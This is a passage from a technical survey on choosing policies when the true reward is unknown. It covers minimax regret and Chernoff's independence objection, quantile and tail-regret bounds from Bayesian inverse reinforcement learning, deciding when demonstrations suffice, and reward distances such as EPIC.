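2. In some problems, minimax regret picks one option out of four, but picks a different one if a fourth option, which it had not chosen, becomes unavailable.
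3. Therefore minimax regret is not a reasonable criterion.

Premise 1 is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Premise 2 can be shown by arithmetic, using one more policy. D, which earlier stood for the circling policy, now stands for a dirt track that returns −50 if R1 is true and 9 if R2 is true.

| Policy | Worst regret without D | Worst regret with D | Mean regret without D | Mean regret with D |
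|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 19 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| D | – | 60 | – | 54.0 |

The dirt track raises the best return under R2 from 1 to 9, which adds 8 points to the regret of A, B and C there. B's worst regret rises to 9. C had no regret under R2, so its regret there rises only to 8, the same as its regret under R1. Minimax regret now picks C, although D is the worst option by far and nobody chooses it. Because R2 has a probability of 0.1, the mean regrets of A, B and C all rise by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and their order does not change.

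The switch still occurs if the car may choose among the policies at random. Without D, suppose it takes A with probability p and B otherwise. Its expected regret is 2(1 − p) under R1 and 1 + 10p under R2. These are equal at p = 1/12, where both are 11/6, and no other mixture of A, B and C has a smaller worst regret. With D available, the best choice is C alone, with a worst regret of 8. This can be checked by giving R1 a weight of 1/7 and R2 a weight of 6/7, which makes the average regrets about 16.3 for A, 8 for B, 8 for C and 8.6 for D. Every mixture therefore averages at least 8, and its worst regret cannot be smaller than its average. Only mixtures of B and C average exactly 8, and any share of B pushes the regret under R2 above 8.

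Weights of this kind are the least favourable priors of the previous section, and they show how large the switch is. Without D, the best mixture is optimal if R2 has a probability of 1/6. With D, C is optimal if R2 has a probability between 6/7 and 13/15. A designer who follows minimax regret thus acts as if R2 were unlikely until somebody points out the dirt track, and then as if it were very likely, even though nobody has learned anything new about the commuter.

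Such reversals are easy to produce. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is uniquely best in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable option. A, for example, is the best policy under R1. If D is replaced by a policy E that returns 24 under R1 and −200 under R2, and the designer chooses a single policy, A wins with a worst regret of 14, against 16 for B, 22 for C and 201 for E. Whoever chooses the extra policy can make A, B or C win.

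The trouble extends beyond rules that take the maximum regret. Anderson and Zachary consider every rule that minimises some continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets. They prove that, with at least three options, any such rule that respects independence amounts to minimising expected cost under some fixed probabilities for the scenarios. Among these rules, therefore, only those that minimise average regret can satisfy Chernoff's axiom.

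### Axioms for choosing without probabilities

Several people at the time hoped that axioms would settle which criterion to use. John Milnor used axioms to study a range of criteria in 1951, as the RAND record of *Games Against Nature* describes. According to Puppe and Schlag (2006), Milnor's original axioms characterise maximin if the sets of possible payoffs in different states overlap. But if the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all others, one can ignore the bad states without breaking the axioms. In the commuter example, returns run from 2 to 10 under R1 and from −10 to 1 under R2. If no other returns were possible, the designer could ignore R2 and choose A. Puppe and Schlag find a similar dependence for minimax regret.

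The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed four axioms, which Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, sets out. In plain words:

- If some options drop out and at least one of the chosen ones is left, the chosen ones that are left are still the choice.
- Relabelling the options or the states changes nothing.
- Deleting a state in which every option has the same result as in another state changes nothing.
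- An option that dominates a chosen option is also chosen, and an option that a rejected one dominates is also rejected. (One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some.)

Minimax regret breaks the first axiom, as the dirt track shows, and averaging with equal weights breaks the third. Denœux gives an example with two shares whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. The first pays 49, 70 or 2 and the second pays 22, 76 or 25, so the second has the higher average, at 41 against 40.3. Splitting the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, changes the averages to 42.5 for the first share and 36.25 for the second, which reverses their order. A benchmark that gives every candidate reward the same weight has this problem whenever it lists one reward twice. Worst-case regret does not have this problem. Neither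 does a mean under a real prior, because splitting a state also splits its probability.

Arrow and Hurwicz showed that, under some regularity assumptions, the four axioms together make the choice depend only on the best and worst results of each option. Two such rules are maximin and Hurwicz's own criterion, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst results. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose one option returns 0, 0 and 10 in three states, and another returns 10, 10 and 0. Each option returns the same result in the first state as in the second, so these states can be merged, leaving 0 and 10 for one option and 10 and 0 for the other. Relabelling the states turns one option into the other, so the two must tie. Relabelling the original three states also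 makes the second option equivalent to a third that returns 0, 10 and 10. The third option must therefore tie with the first, even though it is never worse and is better in the middle state.

This result is awkward for a safety evaluator, because a policy that fails under two of three possible rewards ranks no lower than one that fails under only one, as long as their best and worst returns are the same. Each of the four axioms looks harmless on its own, but according to the post, they become inconsistent if one also requires a strict preference for an option that is never worse and sometimes better. The post also credits the axioms to an earlier discussion paper by Chernoff, from which Hurwicz took them.

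Savage himself turned to probabilities. In 1954 he published axioms which imply that a person maximises expected utility under his or her subjective probabilities. Manski recounts in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* that Savage argued that to be rational is to follow these axioms. In the preface to a later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) credits the book with a role in the "personalistic" movement among Bayesians. Someone who follows the axioms, measures utility by the return and gives R2 a probability of 0.1 chooses A, with or without the dirt track. But the axioms do not help the designer who could not name a probability. Manski also notes that Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg questioned both whether people obey the axioms and whether they ought to.

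### Replies to Chernoff

One reply is to weaken the independence axiom until minimax regret satisfies it. A rule whose choice depends on the menu does not come from a single ranking of all options. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, explain that Takashi Hayashi in 2008 and Stoye in 2011 therefore started from choice functions, which specify what to pick from each menu. Hayashi found axioms that only regret-based rules satisfy, and Stoye gave eight that only minimax regret satisfies. As Anderson and Zachary explain, Stoye replaces independence with two conditions. The first is that if each option's outcome is the same in every scenario, a new option cannot change the choice unless it is chosen. The second is that the same holds if, in each scenario, some existing option is at least as good as the new one.

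The circling policy satisfies the second condition, since it returned −10 under both rewards. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, make the same point about a gambler with a ten-dollar bill, whose choice between lottery tickets should not depend on the possibility of burning the bill. Adding a dominated option never changes the regrets of the other options. People do not always meet this requirement. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36 percent of one group took a pen instead of six dollars. In another group, which could also choose an uglier pen, 46 percent took the original one. The dirt track, however, is better than every existing policy under R2, so Stoye's conditions do not cover it.

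In exchange, minimax regret satisfies another kind of independence, which Lim and Park include in their list of Stoye's axioms. It requires that mixing every option with the same fixed lottery not change the choice. Maximin violates this requirement. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the car will not start, in which case the commuter takes a bus that returns 0 under R1 and 20 under R2. The expected returns are then 5 and 5 for A, 4 and 10 for B, and 1 and 10.5 for C. Maximin switches from C to A because of a bus ride that the choice of policy does not affect. All regrets halve, so minimax regret still picks B. Expected return satisfies both kinds of independence, but it needs a prior.

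Manski rejects Chernoff's first premise instead. He points out that Chernoff defended it only by saying he felt a reasonable criterion would satisfy it, although others, such as the game theorist Ken Binmore, have since agreed with Chernoff. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that obeying such axioms is not in itself a sound test of a criterion, and that the context of the decision matters. Manski asks whether breaking the axiom makes anyone worse off. He observes that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, so breaking the axiom never leads to an option that is worse than another in some states and better in none. In a paper he revised in April 2026, Manski still recommends minimax regret as a reasonable way to act when several hypotheses fit the evidence, without accepting one of them and rejecting the rest.

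This reply is correct, but A, B, C and D are all undominated, so the absence of domination gives no reason to move from B to C. The defender could say that the dirt track shows how much there was to gain under R2, and that a designer who cares about missed opportunities should take this into account. That would be a good reason if the four policies were simply the roads that exist, but not if somebody added the fourth to change the result. Anderson and Zachary worry about this kind of manipulation because Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret every year to decide which reinforcements of the electricity network to start. In their three-project example, the rule selects both X and Y if Z is not on the list, but only Y if it is, so a firm could stop X just by proposing Z.

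Chernoff's objection also weakens as the designer becomes willing to say something about probabilities. If R2 has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the highest mean regrets with D available are 17.1 for A, 8.3 for B, 8 for C and 54 for D, so adding D still changes the choice from B to C. If the range ends at 0.8, B's figure drops to 7.6 and B is chosen with or without D. Galeazzi and Marti give an example in which limiting the range does not prevent such a change. Their player gives an opponent's move a probability between 0.25 and 1 and is indifferent between three actions, but when one of these becomes unavailable, the player is no longer indifferent between the other two. Anderson and Zachary recommend a compromise in which planners name a few core scenarios and state that certain extreme ones are less likely than these.

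They also consider replacing the best result in each scenario with the median, which their theorem about added options does not cover. In the commuter example, B still wins when the dirt track is added. But the median, unlike ordinary regret, can be affected by policies that are worse than an existing one under both rewards. Suppose D is replaced with two copies of a policy that returns −100 under R1 and 0.9 under R2. C is better under both rewards, but the copies change the median return from 8 to 2 under R1 and from 0 to 0.9 under R2. C's largest shortfall from the median is now 0 and B's is 0.9, so C wins.

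### Rules that a decision maker would abandon

In July 2026 Lim and Park raised a difficulty about time rather than menus. A designer may adopt the rule with the smallest worst-case regret and then, after seeing the data, no longer want to follow it. A criterion is dynamically consistent if the action its chosen rule prescribes for each data set still looks best once those data have arrived.

The commuter's question gives an example. Before asking, the designer's best plan without randomising is to choose A if the answer favours R1 and C if it favours R2. If the answer favours R1, both rewards are still possible, because the commuter sometimes errs. If the designer now applies minimax regret again to the same two rewards, the worst regrets are 11, 2 and 8 as before, and the choice is B. The designer has abandoned the plan, and the answer has not affected the choice. Lim and Park trace this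 to the absence of a prior, because updating the set of all priors gives back the same set if every state could have produced the data.

One could object that nobody would reason in this way after seeing the data. Lim and Park therefore look for the beliefs that would justify sticking to the plan. Their main example, which they take from Stoye, is a trial in which a coin toss decides whether each of 1,100 patients receives an old or a new treatment. Suppose 1,000 get the old one and 550 of them recover, while 100 get the new one and 99 recover. The minimax-regret rule calculates

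100 × (0.99 − 0.5) − 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 49 − 50 = −1,

and recommends the old treatment because the result is negative. In effect, it compares successes minus failures, which come to 98 for the new treatment and 100 for the old. Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior for this problem is certain that the success rates differ by one particular amount, here about 0.023. The data suggest a difference of 0.44, with a standard error below 0.02. To defend the recommendation after the trial, one would have to hold on to a belief that the trial has made almost incredible.

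Coin tosses would practically never split 1,100 patients so unevenly, and when the groups are equal in size the rule picks the treatment with the higher success rate. But milder versions of the conflict occur in real data. Lim and Park reanalysed a field experiment in Saudi Arabia, in which some men learned that more of their peers supported women working outside the home than they had thought. The outcome was whether a man signed his wife up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 23 percent of the 30 informed men did so, compared with 6 percent of the 16 others. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level in a conventional test, but the minimax-regret rule advised against informing such men. Conflicts of this sort occurred in 18 subgroups, though in 16 of them the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level. Lim and Park formed many overlapping subgroups, so some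 of these effects may be due to chance, but the rule conflicts with the evidence either way. More often, minimax regret recommended informing the men where the test was too cautious to do so.

The rule can also give a study no weight. In another of Lim and Park's examples, two studies estimate a policy's effect in other places. The effect in the place of interest may differ from the effect in the first study by up to 2 points, and from the effect in the second by up to 1 point. Under certain conditions, which hold here, the minimax regret decision depends only on the sign of the estimate from the second, more relevant study. Suppose the first study estimates an effect of 5 and the second estimates −0.05, each with a standard error of 1. The rule rejects the policy, even though subtracting 1.96 standard errors and the full 2 points from the first estimate still leaves an effect of 1.04.

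Their repair is to plan with the beliefs that one will actually use later. The designer states how likely each data set D is, μ(D), and a set Q(D) of probability distributions over the rewards that will still seem credible after D. The best decision rule δ then minimises

Σ μ(D) · [largest mean regret of δ(D) over all distributions in Q(D)].

Each data set has its own term in this sum. If every combination of actions is allowed, the designer can minimise each term separately, so the plan contains the action the designer will want after each data set. The values μ(D) do not affect these actions as long as they are positive. Suppose the designer will give R2 a probability between 0.05 and 0.15 after an answer for R1. The largest mean regrets are 1.65 for A, 1.95 for B and 7.6 for C, so the plan is to choose A after that answer, and the designer will still prefer A when it comes. In the trial,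 the designer chooses the new treatment if Q(D) covers a confidence interval for the treatment effect.

The original rule minimizes worst-case expected regret by definition, so the repaired rule can at best match it. The designer must also choose the sets Q(D), and a 90 percent and a 99 percent confidence region may lead to different actions. Chernoff's objection still applies, because Lim and Park's axioms for the repaired rule require independence only among options whose payoffs depend on the data alone. If Q(D) still contains every probability for R2, adding the dirt track still moves the choice from B to C.

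How serious the inconsistency is depends on the decision. Someone comparing reward learning methods before any data arrive, or a regulator that can commit to a published rule, has a good reason to use worst-case expected regret over all possible data sets. An engineer who has one data set and must decide whether to release the resulting policy should ask which possibilities remain credible given that data set, which can't be determined from a method's good worst-case score.

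### What a worst-case score has to declare

A ranking by worst-case regret means little unless readers know which rewards it covers, because adding even a very improbable reward can change the ranking. Suppose we add a third reward, under which A and C return 5 and B returns −5. The worst regrets of A, B and C become 11, 10 and 8, so C replaces B as the method with the lowest worst-case regret. If this reward had a probability of one in a thousand, it would add only about 0.01 to B's mean regret. Anderson and Zachary show that if a decision consists of n continuous quantities, then under certain convexity conditions at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice, however many the planner lists. An evaluator should therefore publish the full set of rewards, give a reason for its limits, and say which reward produced each method's worst regret.

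The declaration should also state the units of reward. If R2 is multiplied by ten, the regrets of A, B and C under it become 110, 10 and 0, and the minimax-regret choice changes from B to C.

The evaluator also has to fix the set of comparison policies, which affects the result only through the best return that any of them achieves under each reward. If that return is the true optimum over everything the car can do, a new policy cannot change it. But if the evaluator compares only the submitted policies, each new entry can change the standard for all the others. In practice, the standard is often the best return that any optimiser has found so far. If a stronger optimiser later finds the dirt track, B and C change places even though nobody has run either of them again. The evaluator also has to say whether forbidden behaviour counts, for example whether the dirt track's 9 points still set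 the standard under R2 if the track is illegal.

Separate worst-case results do not combine easily, either. Anderson and Zachary describe two independent projects, each of which has a regret of 3 in one scenario if it goes ahead and 4 in another if it does not. Under minimax regret, each should go ahead if judged alone, but only one should if they are judged together, because the worst regret is 4 with one project, 6 with both and 8 with neither. Testing two parts of a system separately may thus favour a different design from testing them together, so the evaluator has to say which was done.

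All of this is best settled before the results are in. If researchers publish each method's regret under every reward, and the best return used to calculate it, others could recompute the ranking when they disagree with the set of rewards or find a better policy.

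## Worst-case and tail regret when the true reward is unknown

Outside a benchmark, we cannot compute a policy's true regret, but we can compute what it would be under each reward consistent with the human data. If the data narrow the reward to a set of possibilities, the largest of these regrets is an upper bound on the true regret. If the data give a posterior over rewards, we can compute a threshold that the true regret has at most, say, a 5 percent probability of exceeding.

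### Asking questions until the worst regret is small

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, developed a procedure for the first case:

1. Write down constraints on the reward, such as an upper and a lower limit for each step. Every reward that satisfies them counts as possible.
2. Find the policy whose largest regret over the possible rewards is smallest. Note which reward causes that regret, and which rival policy is best under it.
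3. Stop if the largest regret is acceptable.
4. Otherwise, ask the user whether the reward for one particular step is at least b, the midpoint of its remaining range. Either answer halves the range. Return to step 2.

The set in step 2 usually contains infinitely many rewards. The program therefore keeps a short list of rewards with their best policies, finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret on that list, and searches the whole set for a reward under which this policy has higher regret. If it finds one, it adds it to the list and repeats the process.

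Suppose the commuter can take a motorway, which takes 15 minutes and has a toll, or a free ring road, which takes 20. The commuter dislikes the toll as much as some unknown number of extra minutes, between 0 and 10. Either road has a worst-case regret of 5 minutes, and choosing by coin toss limits the expected regret to 2.5. Asking the commuter whether the toll is worse than 5 extra minutes reduces the regret to zero, even though it doesn't reveal exactly how bad the toll is, because the answer determines which road is better.

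Regan and Boutilier tried two rules for choosing the question. One picks the step with the widest remaining range. The other, called "current solution", multiplies each range by how often the chosen policy or its rival takes that step, then picks the step with the largest product. If there is also a 40-minute ferry with a view worth between 0 and 15, the first rule picks the view, although the ferry can never beat the ring road, while the second picks the toll.

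The experiments compared minimax regret with maximin by pairing each criterion with each question rule. They used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered without error from a hidden true reward. Minimax regret with the current-solution rule found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and proved a policy optimal after fewer than 100 on average. At that point, 67.8 percent of the total width of the reward ranges remained. The widest-range rule cut this to 15.6 percent but reduced regret more slowly. Except at the very start, minimax regret with the current-solution rule also had a higher worst-case return than either maximin method, even though maximin maximises worst-case return, because its questions were about the rewards that mattered.

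A larger test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 900 unknown rewards. The worst-case regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 percent of the rewards on average. Maximin with the same question rule asked about 68 percent of them. For this test, Regan and Boutilier replaced the slow exact calculation with an approximation that can only underestimate the worst-case regret, so a result near zero does not quite guarantee that the worst-case regret is that low. The true regret, which only the experimenters could measure, also fell almost to zero.

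The guarantee also requires correct answers, since one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers for future work.

In a more recent paper, Lazzati and Metelli apply the worst case to uses of a reward other than planning. They define the "uninformativeness" of human data for a task as the smallest worst-case loss achievable with those data. In their example, a simulated person called Alice likes three kinds of object on a road to different degrees, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers one policy to another. After six pieces of feedback, the difference in return could still be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, a range that includes zero and so leaves open which policy she prefers. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the feasible set could be wrong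 by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves a regret bound that holds for every reward in a finite class of n candidates, even though the learner never observes its reward. The learner answers a series of T prompts and compares each answer with a demonstrated one. It lowers a candidate reward's weight if the demonstration is suboptimal under that reward, and raises it if the learner's own answer is suboptimal. Regret grows at most in proportion to √(T log n), so squaring n raises the bound by only about 41 percent. Because the demonstrations may be far from optimal, low regret here presumably means only that the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator.

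### Why a quantile instead of the worst case

A worst case over the possible rewards is useful only if the data rule some rewards out. Under Bradley–Terry and similar models of human error, the data never rule out any reward, because any choice could have been a mistake. Every reward keeps some probability, so the worst case covers all of them.

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) showed how badly an absolute worst-case bound can rank policies. They gave a simulated car one 100-step demonstration, in which the driver changed lanes at random and hit nobody, and then used the bound to rank three policies. The bound compares how often the demonstrator and the policy encounter each feature, such as a lane or a collision, and assumes that people care only about the feature with the largest difference.

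| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on regret | 95 percent quantile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps right and avoids cars | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The quantile bound ranks the policies correctly, but the worst-case bound ranks the only safe one last. That policy stays in the right-hand lane, unlike the demonstrator, and differences in lane arise more often than collisions. The demonstrator keeps swerving around cars, so a reward that depends only on lanes is very unlikely, but the worst-case bound ignores likelihood. This bound is a crude baseline, and a worst case over a well-constrained set of rewards would probably do better.

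Brown and Niekum compute the quantile bound as follows:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior, using a random walk that visits each region of rewards in proportion to its probability.
2. Calculate the policy's regret under each reward.
3. Sort the N regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Report the regret at position k, where

k = Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

The level α sets which quantile of the regret to bound, known in finance as the value at risk. The middle term is a margin for having only N samples, and z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. With α = 0.95 and 1,000 samples, the quantile would be the 950th smallest regret, and the margin moves it to the 961st. With 100 samples, it moves from the 95th to the 99th. The formula assumes independent samples, but neighbouring steps of a random walk resemble each other, so the margin should probably be wider.

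To fix the scale of the reward, Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the feature weights to add up to 1.

In 200 random gridworlds, the 95 percent bound was at or above the true regret 98 percent of the time. After one demonstration, the bound averaged 0.94. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire was 142.59 and would have taken 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94.

### How the level changes the choice

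In the running example, policy A has regret 0 with probability 0.9 and regret 11 with probability 0.1. The 95 percent quantile of its regret is therefore 11, and the 85 percent quantile is 0.

| Policy | 95 percent quantile of regret | 85 percent quantile of regret | Mean of the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A designer chooses A at the 85 percent level and B at the 95 percent level, with the switch at exactly 90 percent. Nothing about the commuter gives a reason to prefer either level. Brown and Niekum let the user's risk aversion determine the level and note that applications commonly use 90 percent or more.

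A quantile also ignores how bad the cases beyond it are. If A's return under R2 were −1,000 instead of −10, its 85 percent quantile would still be 0. The mean of the worst cases, usually called conditional value at risk, takes their size into account. In the worst fifth of A's cases, half the regrets are 11 and half are 0, so the mean is 5.5. With a return of −1,000, it would be 500.5. This mean still depends on a chosen level, but it changes gradually with that level, and A becomes the best policy only if the mean covers more than the worst 55 percent of cases. Brown and Niekum mention it as a possible replacement for the quantile in their method. It seems the better default for safety, although it requires the posterior to be right about the size of rare losses as well as their probability.

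Both measures use regret, so adding an option can still change the choice among the others, as in Chernoff's objection. With the dirt track available, the 95 percent quantiles of regret are 19 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C, so C replaces B as the choice. The means of the worst fifth are 9.5 for A, 5.5 for B and 8 for C, so B remains the choice under that measure.

Some researchers apply tail measures to the return instead of the regret. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises uncertainty by subtracting two standard deviations from the mean. Its gridworld has a short cut across a tile whose reward the demonstrations do not determine. The short cut has a posterior mean value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around. The penalty lowers the short cut's value to 2.7, so the agent goes around. In the running example, the same rule gives −4 for A, 2.4 for B and 1.3 for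 C, so it selects B. The 5 percent quantile of the return is −10 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so choosing by this quantile selects C. A paper that reports "tail performance" should therefore say whether it means the tail of the return or of the regret.

### The policy that does nothing

The best-known result with a tail measure comes from the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) inferred a posterior from 12 ranked demonstrations, none very good. Because the learned rewards might give a few points for every moment the game lasted, they tested a policy that never releases the ball. It plays until the emulator times out after almost 100,000 steps and scores nothing. Its expected return under the posterior was 6,256, three times that of a policy that played well, but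 its 5 percent quantile was −134.9, the lowest of the policies they tested.

A year later, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* with reward features trained differently, and the wrong policy had the better tail value. The table compares the do-nothing policy with one trained on the most probable reward. The units differ between the two papers, so only values from the same posterior can be meaningfully compared.

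| Posterior | Policy | Expected return | 5 percent quantile of return | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Trained | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 |
| 2019 | Does nothing | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0 |
| 2020, 12 demonstrations | Trained | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| 2020, 12 demonstrations | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2020, 14 demonstrations | Trained | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401.0 |
| 2020, 14 demonstrations | Does nothing | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

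The likely reason is that the best demonstration scored only 32 points. The trained policy reached the top layers of bricks, which no demonstration had shown, and the rankings were consistent with people wanting only the lower bricks hit. A low tail value may thus mean that a policy is bad or merely unfamiliar, and a designer who rejected every policy with a low tail value would have rejected the best one. Brown and colleagues added one run of each policy to the rankings, with the trained one at the top and the do-nothing one at the bottom, and the updated posterior rated both correctly. This correction depended on someone thinking to include the do-nothing policy.

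The result was clearer in Beam Rider, a shooting game, where the do-nothing policy had the highest expected return, 102.5, but a 5 percent quantile of −1,557.1. Four policies that actually played had quantiles between 7.9 and 31.5. The mean and the quantile ranked human play in the same order in both Beam Rider and the racing game Enduro, including play by people who deliberately avoided hitting enemies or rammed other cars. The quantile was useful mainly when a policy did something that no demonstrator had done.

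These experiments use the return rather than the regret because computing the regret requires the best achievable return under every sampled reward, and training an agent on just one reward took more than ten hours. Once the average features a fixed policy encounters have been measured, computing its return under 200,000 rewards takes one matrix multiplication.

### Deciding when demonstrations suffice

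A robot can also use a bound on regret to decide when to stop asking for help. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) calculate the quantile of regret for each starting state, ask for a demonstration where it is highest, and stop when it is below a threshold everywhere. Bajgar and colleagues later used this method, called ActiveVaR, for comparison. In one gridworld, where only a few states were informative, asking at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst actual regret below 0.01. Brown, Cui and Niekum also applied the idea to a robot arm learning where to put a vase on a cluttered table, with the distance between the robot's placement and the person's as the loss. Asking about the riskiest of 50 random table layouts led to smaller errors than asking about one chosen at random.

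A threshold in raw reward units means little to most users. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide the regret by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random. This ratio can exceed 1, unlike the normalised regret used earlier, which divides by the gap between the best and worst policies. The robot treats the demonstrations as sufficient when the 95 percent quantile of this ratio is below a threshold such as 0.3. Trinh and colleagues compared this with two rules of thumb. One stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other when the policy reproduces a held-out set of demonstrations.

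In simulated grids and driving tasks, the quantile rule was almost always right about whether the regret was below the threshold, and it needed at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Waiting for the policy to settle was sometimes quicker but much less accurate, since a policy can stop changing just because the last few demonstrations were redundant. Older theoretical bounds would have required between 65,000 and 3.7 million demonstrations, depending on the bound and the threshold.

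Eleven people then taught the robot themselves. With the quantile rule, they had to demonstrate 22 percent of the states in the grid task, against 45 and 64 percent with the other two rules. In the driving task, they had to demonstrate 25 percent, against 69 and 60 percent. They also rated the quantile rule's policies higher on average, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

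Bajgar and colleagues object that ActiveVaR can ask in the wrong place. If the only doubtful turn is the last one before home, every trip that includes it has a high possible regret, and the system may ask about the first turn out of the office car park, where the answer is obvious. Their method looks for the individual decisions that might be costly and asks for the demonstration expected to reveal most about them. The goal is a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior, which is again a condition on a quantile. They prove that the expected number of questions needed is at most

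4h |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| / (δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and h is a limit on the initial uncertainty about which actions are costly. For a 10-by-10 board with four actions, β = 4, ε = δ = 0.1 and a discount factor of, say, 0.9, this comes to about 1.5 trillion questions. In the experiment on such boards described earlier, 50 were enough. The theorem proves that the questions end at some point, but for planning a budget it is no use.

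### If the posterior is wrong

The main objection to all these quantile bounds is that they depend on the posterior being accurate. The confidence margin covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples. If the posterior is wrong, drawing more samples only makes the estimate of the wrong quantile more precise.

Brown and Niekum's own results show how this can happen. They had a simulated demonstrator act at random 20 percent of the time and varied how reliable the learner assumed the demonstrator was. With the reliability coefficient (the β of earlier sections) between about 1 and 10, the bounds were accurate and tighter than the worst case. With a coefficient of 50, the learner treated the mistakes as deliberate choices, and the bound was often below the true regret. Earlier studies had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators, so 50 was a plausible choice. Brown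 and Niekum left tuning the coefficient to later work.

Trinh and colleagues offer a partial answer. In their simulations, the robot wrongly declared success less than 5 percent of the time until about 20 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Their human participants gave fewer suboptimal demonstrations than that, 14 percent in the grid task and 8 percent in the driving task. Trinh and colleagues also suggest estimating each person's reliability in a separate session before teaching starts. None of this would reveal a feature missing from the reward model. Brown and colleagues concede in their 2020 paper that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the random walk has explored the posterior properly and the preferences are accurate. They list detecting a missing feature as future work.

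A designer can at least check how much a bound depends on the assumed reliability. Suppose R1 and R2 start out equally likely and the commuter's one answer favours R1. If the designer assumes that such answers are 96 percent reliable, R2 has a probability of 0.04, and the 95 percent quantile of A's regret is 0. At 94 percent, A's quantile is 11. B's quantile is 2 in both cases, and would still be 2 if the commuter had answered at random.

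## Distances between reward functions that bound regret

A reward distance compares the learned reward directly with the true one. It requires no policy or posterior, whereas a quantile bound covers one policy and is only as reliable as its posterior. For some distances, a theorem bounds the regret that can result from optimising the learned reward. The two main proposals are EPIC, from 2020, and STARC, a family of distances from 2023.

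### Why raw differences mislead

Skalse and colleagues point out that the Euclidean distance between two reward functions (the square root of the summed squared differences) can be arbitrarily large when the rewards are equivalent and arbitrarily small when they are opposite. Suppose three routes home take 15, 20 and 40 minutes, and the reward is minus the travel time. Measuring the time in seconds changes the rewards to −900, −1,200 and −2,400, which are about 2,783 away from the original rewards even though both sets rank the routes identically. Dividing the original rewards by 1,000 also preserves the ranking, but the result is only about 0.09 away from its own negative, under which the slowest route is best.

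Correlation ignores scale, but potential shaping can still distort it. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent that must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, and added shaping to the true reward. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the correlation-based distance between the original and shaped rewards was 0.64, where 0 means perfect correlation and 0.71 means none.

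One could instead correlate the returns of whole episodes, because most of the shaping cancels when rewards are summed. The rest depends on the starting state, so the method fails if starting states vary. Gleave and colleagues found that it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards in a simple task where a point moves along a line.

### How EPIC works

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Gleave and colleagues compute it in three steps:

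1. Remove the shaping from each reward by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)],

where the evaluator draws the states S and S′ and the action A at random, independently of one another.

2. Draw steps from a coverage distribution, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards on those steps.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

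The formula in step 1 uses the average reward for leaving a state. Shaping that raises the reward for arriving at s′ also lowers the reward for leaving it, and the two effects cancel.

For example, let there be two junctions, X and Y, and a discount factor of 0.5. A reward function gives 0 for staying at X, 2 for driving from X to Y, −4 for driving back and −2 for staying at Y. It seems to express strong preferences, but it is pure shaping, with a potential of 0 at X and 4 at Y. If both junctions are equally likely, the average reward is 1 for leaving X, −3 for leaving Y and −1 overall. The corrected reward for driving from X to Y is therefore

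2 + 0.5 × (−3) − 1 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0,

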